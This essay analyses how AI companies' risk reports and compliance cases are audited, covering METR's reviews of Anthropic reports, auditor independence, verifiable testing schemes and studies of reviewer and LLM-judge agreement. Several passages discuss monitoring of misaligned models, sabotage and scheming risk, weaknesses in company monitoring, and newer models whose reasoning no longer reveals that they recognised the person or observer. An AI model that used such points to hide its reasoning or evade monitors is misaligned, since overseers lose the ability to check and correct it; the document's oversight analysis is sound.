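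The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, suggests sampling what a model does when it detects no observer. Steinhardt is less keen on reviewing random conversations, because that doesn't help anticipate problems.

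### Does the conclusion follow?

METR's May review is the clearest public example of an auditor rejecting an argument. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, even if the answers were counted correctly. It objected to the small sample, the survey's framing, and questions that offered too few gradations. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

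METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate research, but a model that greatly speeds up research without automating it could also contribute to the danger. METR identified this gap from its knowledge of the subject, without needing secret data.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It said it would likely have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report alone. Saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore be accurate but rather misleading. The distinction between agreeing with the conclusion and finding the report sufficient is especially important for a compliance case, because a provider with a duty to justify its conclusion doesn't meet that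 duty just by being right.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR published two reviews, one of the original and one of the expected revision, and recommended reading the first. If an auditor reviewed only the revision, a company could correct its argument before publication and leave readers with the impression that the auditor had found nothing wrong. METR had fewer objections to Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which it had read in unredacted form in March. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

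### What did the company leave out?

Two later reviews, both of Anthropic's August report, show how much a reader of the public version could miss.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Because their agreement rests mainly on limited capabilities, it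 won't last long if the next model is much more capable.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers know this only because METR told them, and they still can't see the examples. The reviewers had a similar problem with the internal version, since they had no logs or interviews to help them find out what it had left out.

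METR went much further in an eleven-week assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not ask to try the company's unreleased models.

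*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a comparison of the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

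The published sentence was true of the central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was about which side of 2 the true figure fell on. The omission matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for accelerated progress.

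METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. The part of the estimate based on benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny adds that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. So METR could show that Anthropic had sounded too sure of "less than 2", but could not determine the right number.

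The table shows how far METR got with four checks in each case. It leaves out a fifth, whether the parts METR needed were there, because METR could check that every time.

| METR's work | What it had | Checks it reached | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, review on automated research | The report and some non-public material | Tracing and inference; omissions from the argument | Whether the company held other relevant evidence |
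| June 2026, test of Mythos 5 | The model, through an API, and a little information | Evidence, through its own tests | The upper limit of the model's abilities |
| October 2026, review on misalignment | The internal report only | Inference; tracing within the report; omissions from the public version | Whether the evidence was genuine and complete |
| November 2026, review and assessment on automated research | The internal report, company data and interviews | All four, in part | Whether the records were complete, since Anthropic supplied them and could decline requests |

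Anthropic redacted nothing from the lightweight October review. But it removed from the November assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers of that assessment had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", METR wrote. The October review probably needed no redactions because a reviewer who has seen only a report has few secrets to reveal.

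### Who chooses the auditor?

In these reviews, the company being audited chose the reviewers and decided what they could see. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but thezvi noted that it had not done so. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. An auditor that refuses a fee has one less reason to please the client, but it may still want to be invited back.

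In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to follow the independence rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

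METR's findings count somewhat against the charge that it is too friendly. A friendly evaluator would probably not have published "far from adequate", or pointed out that the private report expressed less certainty than the public one. But METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk in each of these reviews, and outsiders can't tell whether that is because the conclusions were right. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. The public would then have to judge from the timing whether an unwelcome finding was the reason.

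The terms have improved since the October review, when Anthropic could still veto publication. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

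Working inside the company can give auditors access to its staff, but it may also make them less independent. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who receive a million documents get no more done than auditors who receive nothing, and that they mainly need access to people. But he also worries that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays may find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help a little, but they would be replaced just as they learned where to look.

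The EU is trying to define independence more precisely. Providers of models with systemic risk may need external evaluators under the Code of Practice, and the AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published the workshop report on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the relevant field, be skilled in testing for systemic risks, and be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office may still change its views.

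Operational influence may be the hardest of these to avoid. An evaluator who accepts no money can still depend on the provider for a laptop, a login and introductions to the right engineers. If the AI Office scored this dependence strictly, it could mark down the evaluators with the deepest access, who are best placed to notice an omission. It might do better to assess whether the provider can use the dependence to change a finding.

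The EU requirements are also about people who test models. METR's experience with Mythos 5 shows that testing a model and judging a written argument are different jobs. A team could be very good at extracting dangerous capabilities from a model but poor at noticing that a survey proves little. Chiodo thinks an audit team should have a counterpart for each role on the development team, because a team can't audit a role it doesn't understand.

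### What financial auditors have

Companies also pay their financial auditors, yet investors rely on the auditors' opinions. Financial auditors have several advantages over anyone who audits an AI company today.

Published accounting standards determine how a company must measure its profits and debts, and separate auditing standards govern how much evidence the auditor has to collect. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances under the accounting standards, not on whether the company is a good investment. An AI auditor could give a similarly limited opinion, that a Model Report fairly presents the provider's evidence under the Code. That opinion would be useful, but it would not mean that the model was safe.

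Financial auditors also consider materiality. An error is material if it could change a reader's decision. For the claim "not yet by a factor of 2", a difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial in itself, but it looks material if a threshold is nearby and the writer privately thinks the company may already have crossed it.

A financial auditor can ask the client's bank for the balance. AI companies have fewer outside parties that can confirm their claims, but they have some. All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so an auditor could have asked that partner for its own records of the network. An auditor could also ask cloud providers, which know how much computing a customer bought and when.

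Finally, investors can sue a negligent financial auditor, and a regulator can penalise it. Organisations that review AI risk reports face no comparable regime. Liability would give them a reason to investigate thoroughly, but it might also make them write as cautiously as possible and drive small non-profits out of the work. Standards and liability also don't guarantee a good audit. Arthur Andersen was subject to both, yet it approved Enron's accounts for years while the company hid its debts.

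According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the December deadline is only for hiring an auditor, so the audits themselves will probably come later. An auditor who signs a contract in December will have to agree on access and publication rights before knowing exactly what to check.

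There may not be enough people to do the work, either. METR's assessment of one question at one company took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). At that rate, covering three questions at each of the six companies would take about 495 person-weeks, or nine or ten people working for a year. That is a small team by the standards of accounting firms, but its members would need to understand how companies train frontier models, have no ties to any of them, and start again when the next models came out.

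### Checking disclosures in California

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer (lead writer), Marta Ziosi and others, discusses how to implement SB 53, California's transparency law. According to the report, the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The disclosures should also give legislators better evidence for later laws.

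Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the pool of organisations that can carry out verification. They also want the state to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. California still has to decide which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

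How much an auditor can check depends on how specific the framework is. An auditor can ask for dated results if a company promises to run a named set of tests on the final version of each model, but nobody can show that a company broke a promise to "test appropriately before release". The hardest check is for risks missing from the company's documents. An incident report may reveal such a risk, but only after it has caused harm and the company has noticed.

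The list of contributors also shows how small the field is. By publication, one of the writers had moved to Anthropic, an adviser had moved to OpenAI, and another writer had moved to the state office that receives companies' disclosures under SB 53. These moves suggest that California will struggle to find experts who have never worked for a company they might have to assess and don't hope to work for one. They are not evidence that the report is biased.

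### Tests that outsiders can replay

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, wants to reduce how much anyone has to trust the auditor. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check*, points out that even when the testing tools are open source, outsiders can't confirm that the company tested the same model it sells, or that the published transcript is complete. The "Model 4.5" that a customer uses today might differ from the "Model 4.5" of tomorrow. Tang proposes three steps:

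1. The company publishes a hash for each version it deploys. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The company also has to be able to run the model deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. It runs its safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can certify what ran there. This creates a record of the inputs and complete transcripts that nobody can alter later.
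3. It places a copy of the exact model in escrow and commits in advance to when it will release it, for instance once public models are already more capable in every risk area that the company tracks. Anyone can then check the hash and rerun the tests.

Before the release date, a company could use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model with that hash produced a particular output, without revealing the model.

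The proposal deals well with forged or edited results and with tests on the wrong model, but it does less to stop a company from running tests elsewhere and not disclosing them. If a model exceeds a danger threshold in 80% of test runs, a company that ran the tests ten times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one reassuring result (1 − 0.8¹⁰). It could then submit a similar configuration for the sealed run. Requiring companies to register every run in advance would make this harder.

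A hash also covers only what goes into it. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors, a hash of the model's weights would still have matched. Tang compares the scheme with the lists that software makers publish of every component in a release, each with its own hash. Such a list could include the filters and their settings. Even then, an outsider who replays the tests can confirm that the results are real, but not that they support the company's conclusion or that the company thought of every relevant test.

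### Secrets and security

Companies have serious reasons for withholding material. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but defended them because the details have commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own work. Helping competitors speed up is also a safety concern, because if METR is right that research is accelerating, publicly explaining how could accelerate it further. The risks of publishing other evidence are more obvious. Transcripts of biology tests may contain dangerous instructions, and an attacker can learn what to try from a description of where monitoring fails.

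An outsider can't tell a redaction made for these reasons from one made to spare the company embarrassment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since no company could responsibly publish everything. Edwards made the more practical objection that decisions about redactions will be political and commercial, whatever the rule.

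METR responds by disclosing how much its conclusions depend on the hidden material. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. In November it had to state that some redacted information was important, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR could also compare the redacted and unredacted drafts. These measures place little burden on the company and could reasonably become standard.

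Having auditors work on company hardware, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, makes leaks less likely, although it may also let the company watch what they look up. Details of a training method lose their commercial value as competitors catch up, so a company could agree to a date for lifting each redaction, much as Tang suggests for the models themselves. The disclosure would come too late to affect the model's release, but a company that expects readers to see the evidence in two years has a reason to describe it fairly now.

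A government could also read the redacted material without publishing it. The AI Office can already demand documents from providers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary for it to happen. He also endorsed a call for Congress to subpoena the company and see the full assessment. Congress would need expert help to interpret it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about what it meant.

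## How reliably do people and AI systems judge these documents?

METR thought Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence about the risk from automated research. Another competent reviewer might have accepted the survey and objected to something else. If the verdict depends heavily on who reads the case, a provider can fail through bad luck or look for a lenient auditor.

Few studies have tested how often reviewers of assurance arguments agree. Those studies count faults or score short passages, so nobody knows how often two reviewers would agree on whether to accept a complete case.

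### Two people, one argument

The nearest thing to a direct test was a by-product of a 2006 paper, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, in which Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for the kinds of bad reasoning that occur in real safety cases. Two of the researchers separately read three cases, marked whatever they thought was faulty, and then compared notes. The cases were for flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing European airspace as a whole.

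| Safety case | Faults found by reviewer A | Faults found by reviewer B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Part of the difference in the first case is trivial, because reviewer A stopped marking a recurring poor inference after the first few times, while reviewer B marked every instance. But each also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, and they chose different passages. Reviewer A had more training in logic and found a wider variety of faults.

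The two reviewers did agree that the waste store had the most convincing case. So reviewers may agree fairly well about which case is better and still disagree about what is wrong with each. Providers need to know what to fix, but a single reviewer would have told the provider of the first case about only 15 or 18 of the 29 faults that the two found between them.

People also disagree about whether an objection is good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the scores two safety experts gave to 171 defeaters (reasons why a case might fail). A language model wrote the defeaters for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The experts scored each defeater 0, 1 or 2 for how well it explained what the flaw was, where it was, and why it mattered.

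For the cruise control, the experts gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. That sounds passable, but both of them gave 2 points most of the time, so they would often have matched by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement here, so kappa is about −0.02, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The highest of the six kappas was 0.44, for the location of the flaw in the cruise control case. Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all the scores are the same, but these experts clearly had trouble agreeing on which reasons were specific and which were generic.

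Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the scoring, and it agreed with individual experts more consistently than the experts agreed with each other. But the researchers trained it on defeaters that the experts had agreed about, so it may mainly have learned the easy judgements.

Experiments are scarce partly because reviewing a case takes so much time. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a single published case, the argument by Phuong and colleagues that a Google DeepMind model could not cause severe harm by scheming. That is about four person-months for one round of comments. Measuring agreement between reviewers would have required a second team to repeat the work.

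The reviewers found counterexamples to one part of the Google DeepMind argument, the claim that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm and so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth. The reviewers also tried to quantify how strongly the test results supported the claims, but decided that the inputs were too subjective to publish and used labels such as "weak" and "moderate" instead.

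### AIReg-Bench

The best evidence on compliance documents in particular comes from Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*. They wanted to test whether language models can judge compliance with the AI Act, but they needed documents to judge, and companies publish almost none of their technical files. So they had a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts about systems that do not exist. It worked in three steps:

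1. It invented systems for eight high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam proctoring.
2. For each system it took one article of the Act at a time and planned whether and how the system would break it. The five articles covered risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the plans towards compliance and the rest towards violations.
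3. It wrote the excerpt of technical documentation that a provider might produce for that system and article.

Six people with legal training, some of them still students, then scored the excerpts from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Three of them read each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

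Much of the disagreement came from two people. One tended to score about 0.9 points too low and the other 0.6 points too high, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. In a real assessment, it would matter a great deal to a provider which of the two scored its documents. A regulator could reduce this kind of disagreement by having its assessors score the same practice documents and discuss the differences.

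The sharpest disagreement was over Article 9, which requires residual risk to be acceptable. Three experts read the same excerpt about a credit-scoring system, and two gave it a 5 while the third gave it a 1.

Marino and colleagues then gave ten language models the same task and compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores. The models could use only the materials supplied, but the experts could also look things up.

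| Model | Agreement with the median expert (weighted kappa) | Same score | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, and was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. The models tested are all from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

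The best model's 0.863 and the lawyers' 0.651 are different statistics based on different comparisons, so they don't show that the model was more reliable. Each expert's scores were compared with those of two other individuals, while each model's were compared with the experts' median, which reduces the effect of outlying scores. The median also hides disagreement. For the credit-scoring excerpt it was 5, so a model that gave 5 counted as exactly right, even if the expert who gave 1 had spotted a real violation that the others missed.

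The weaker models also tended to be too generous. This is a bigger problem for a regulator than occasional excessive strictness, because providers would complain about scores that were too low but not about scores that were too high. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh cut its average excess from 0.46 points to 0.13, but it got no better at picking out the bad documents, and its agreement with the experts fell from 0.775 to 0.722.

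Newer models are not always better judges of documents. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between paired AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) describes a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

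### Tools that companies can already use

In an earlier study, *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using ChatGPT to check AI Act documentation. They drafted technical files for two open-source systems, one for credit decisions and one for estimating medical expenses, and asked three independent legal experts to assess them. The first tool gave ChatGPT (versions 3.5 and 4) the documentation and a list of questions. The second, DoXpert, searched for the paragraphs relevant to each question and used ChatGPT only to paraphrase them. DoXpert's scores correlated moderately with the experts' judgements, while ChatGPT alone did poorly, especially on long documents.

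These models are old, but the simpler tool also had a weakness unrelated to their age. When a file was too long to process at once, the tool scored each piece separately and kept the highest score for each question. A file with one excellent paragraph about human oversight could therefore get full marks on that question even if a later paragraph contradicted it.

Most available compliance checkers do not read documentation. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, September 2026) selected 12 publicly available checkers from 45. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and only two analyse technical material such as a model's outputs or documentation. The checkers are popular; one questionnaire, run by a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

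The researchers entered descriptions of six imaginary systems, including software that screens CVs, into each of the eight questionnaires and studied the 48 resulting reports. The reports usually gave a risk category and a list of duties. They often failed to establish whether the respondent provided the system or only used it, and their recommendations tended to restate the law without specifying who should do what. Across all 12 tools, coverage was fairly consistent for risk classification but lower for data governance, robustness, cybersecurity and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

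This pattern makes sense because the purpose of CV-screening software, as stated in a questionnaire, is enough to classify it as high-risk, but answers from the person who chose the training data can't establish whether the data were suitable. Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers are useful only for early orientation and may give companies a false sense of compliance.

### A system that drafts the case

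In August 2026, *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* described an AI system that writes the argument. The researchers tried it on PATROLIoT, a device that watches rural areas for wildfires and falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Under that law, the small company behind the device assesses its own compliance, so a weak argument might not be read by anyone outside the company before the product is sold.

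The system starts with one legal requirement and a short description of the product. Software has already split the company's design documents, test reports and audit records into overlapping passages and indexed them by meaning. A language model searches this index, reads the results and refines its search until it judges that it has enough evidence. It then writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, and records the source of each piece of evidence. Everything runs on local computers, so the company need not send confidential files to an AI provider.

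The system produced 70 cases for seven requirements, with 356 items of evidence in total, and 49 of the items had no link to any document. The researchers treat such gaps as useful warnings that the company's documentation is incomplete. That may often be right, but a missing link could also mean that the model made something up, and somebody would have to check which. The researchers did not test whether the other 307 items were correct or whether the documents supported them.

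They also trained a second, smaller model to check whether each piece of text supports the claim above it. In its best configuration, it judged 21 of 24 pairs of statements correctly (88%) on records from an independent auditor. Because the test was so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 96%.

The checker's training examples are a bigger worry. The examples of good support were links the drafting system had made, and the examples of bad support were mismatched pieces from the same cases. If the drafting system had attached weak evidence to a claim, the checker would have learned to treat it as good support. It had little opportunity to learn to tell strong evidence from evidence that is merely on the right subject.

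The product's owner, who was also one of the researchers, reviewed a small sample of the checker's decisions and agreed with only 42% of those from the most accurate version. The other 58% includes decisions the owner was unsure about. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but it gives little reason to think a company could let the checker approve a case unsupervised.

### Language models as reviewers

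In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review four assurance cases from fields such as cars and medical devices. The models applied four criteria, including whether the argument was clear and whether it withstood criticism. Using three styles of instruction and five repetitions, the study produced 960 reviews.

The four models' individual ratings hardly matched, although on average all four rated the cases as middling. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. So a company could not have relied on the models for a verdict, and it could have got a better score by choosing a different model.

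Their comments were more useful. In the case for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that nothing supported the claim that the pump guarded against overinfusion, and suggested the kinds of test results that would. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the same gap, but the case used the label G3 for two different claims, and Gemini flagged both as lacking evidence when only one did. Detailed instructions made the comments more specific, though all four models still sometimes made things up. One of the researchers rated all the reviews, so the judgement that the comments were useful comes mostly from one person.

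### When writing is cheap

In AIReg-Bench, legal experts also scored how realistic it was that a large European company would give each excerpt to an assessor. The median score was 4 out of 5, so they generally found the excerpts convincing, even though a cheap model had written them about systems that didn't exist.

Length and polish used to be weak evidence that a provider had thought about its risks, because one that hadn't would have struggled to write 200 coherent pages about them. Even then the evidence was unreliable, since the Nimrod safety case was long, expensive and wrong. A provider can now use AI to produce those pages in an afternoon, complete with objections and replies.

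A reviewer therefore needs evidence that the writer could not have invented. A language model could produce shortlisting rates for men and women for the applicant-screening company even if nobody had run a test. The result would be much harder to fake if the reviewer brought 500 CVs and watched the software score them. Records held by somebody else and raw logs that the reviewer selects are also harder to fake, so the access discussed in the last section matters more as writing becomes easier to produce.

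AI can also make reviewing cheaper. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that an AI Act assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, so few reviewers will follow every reference in a long file. Software can follow them all, and could have listed every open hazard in the Nimrod case, for example. It can also raise objections that a tired reviewer would not think of, and the provider has to answer only the good ones.

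This is a strong argument for using AI to check consistency, but a weaker one for using it to raise objections, because someone has to sort them. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) tested a fallacy-detection program on sound arguments that resembled common fallacies. The program flagged 30 (57%) of the 53 arguments that three people, who did not know its answers, had confirmed were valid. Its false-alarm rate on the benchmark's ordinary examples of sound reasoning was about 17%.

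Suppose ten of a case's 200 inferences are bad. At the 17% rate, a reviewer would get about 32 false alarms and at most ten real ones. At the higher rate, the reviewer would get more than 100 false alarms. The higher rate may be more accurate for a program like this, because safety arguments often rely on expert opinion and comparisons with earlier systems, which can look like fallacies even when they are reasonable. A better model would raise fewer false alarms, but the experts who scored the cruise control defeaters could not agree even on which objections were well explained.

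A provider could also run the same AI tools on its own draft and rewrite the passages they flag until they flag nothing. Some of those revisions would improve the document, but others would only make it harder to fault. Cross-checking within a file also can't catch errors that someone would have to inspect the product to find, as with the Nimrod.

Automation can help with that kind of checking when the facts are on a computer. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose 43 pass-or-fail checks that run on an AI system before, during and after each release and record the results against articles of the AI Act. They give the example of a credit-advice chatbot that passes its assessment. Three weeks later the company updates the documents the chatbot draws on, and its rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9%, but the written file still gives the old figure. Their software would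 detect that the documents had changed and require a new assessment.

In two business deployments, the checks found everything a manual expert audit had found, with about 75% less labour. This does not show whether they would catch problems the auditors missed. The provider also runs the checks and sets many of the limits itself, so an outsider would need to confirm that it had run them on the real system.

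Tying scores to items that reviewers can inspect may also help them agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), assessors scored security controls from 0 to 3 by checking specified items, such as configuration files and scan reports, against written criteria. Two assessors gave identical scores for 60% of 30 controls, and they differed most where the only evidence was a narrative description. This is very little data, and 60% is not impressive for such a structured task. Reviewers would probably agree even less on a full compliance case, which is mostly narrative.

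## Does having to argue for compliance distort judgement, and what are the alternatives?

A compliance case writer's job is to show that the provider met its duty, and even reliable reviewers start from what the writer chose to include. Critics think people with this job will collect support for the conclusion and overlook evidence against it, often without noticing. Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer, raised this objection to safety cases in older industries. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a related argument about AI companies.

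### Leveson's argument

Leveson began studying safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. She was advising the presidential commission on the disaster, and many people wanted the United States to adopt them. She argued against this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her reasons in *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list thread in which safety engineers discussed a newspaper article. Together with her lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, they give roughly this argument:

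1. People notice and interpret evidence in ways that confirm the goal they have set themselves.
2. The goal of someone writing a safety case is to show that the system is safe.
3. Anyone can find some evidence that a system is safe, even if it is dangerous.
4. Writers will therefore produce a plausible case whether or not the system is safe.
5. Reviewers have the same bias, and no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might choose, so bad cases get through.

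She concludes that detailed rules based on past accidents will work better.

The argument depends most on whether regulators can reliably catch bad cases. If they can, biased writing wastes time but does little harm. Leveson doubts that they can. A European regulator once told her that his staff relied on companies' probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for them to understand. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer.

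Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating British offshore platforms, agrees the bias is a danger. He says this is why the British and Australian regimes rely so heavily on a well-qualified regulator to challenge each case. But Leveson wrote in the 2014 discussion that review will not help if the methods of analysis are inadequate. This is a serious problem for AI because even a skilled evaluator such as METR could not establish the upper limit of a model's abilities by testing.

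Leveson's conclusion that rules work better has less support. In *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, testimony that MIT put online, she cites the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which does not use safety cases. Before 1963 the navy lost a submarine every two or three years, and she says it has lost none since the programme began, although USS Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification, sank in 1968. Wilkinson replies that the navy runs a few similar classes of submarine, so one set of rules can fit them, while oil installations differ greatly in design, equipment and ownership. AI systems probably differ even more. He also found no source for her claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, and says the North Sea figures do not support it. Leveson herself called it "dicey at best" to judge a form of regulation by comparing countries'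 accident rates.

Rules can also give false comfort. As Wilkinson points out, someone who writes a rule is in effect promising that people who follow it will be safe, which is just as hard to prove.

Leveson would prefer engineers to look for dangers while they can still change the design. According to *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a blogger's report of one of her talks, she said that hazard analysis can find problems but "cannot prove that no problems exist". Her approach is good advice for engineers, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the product, and if the law requires acceptable risk, somebody has to judge when the search has gone far enough.

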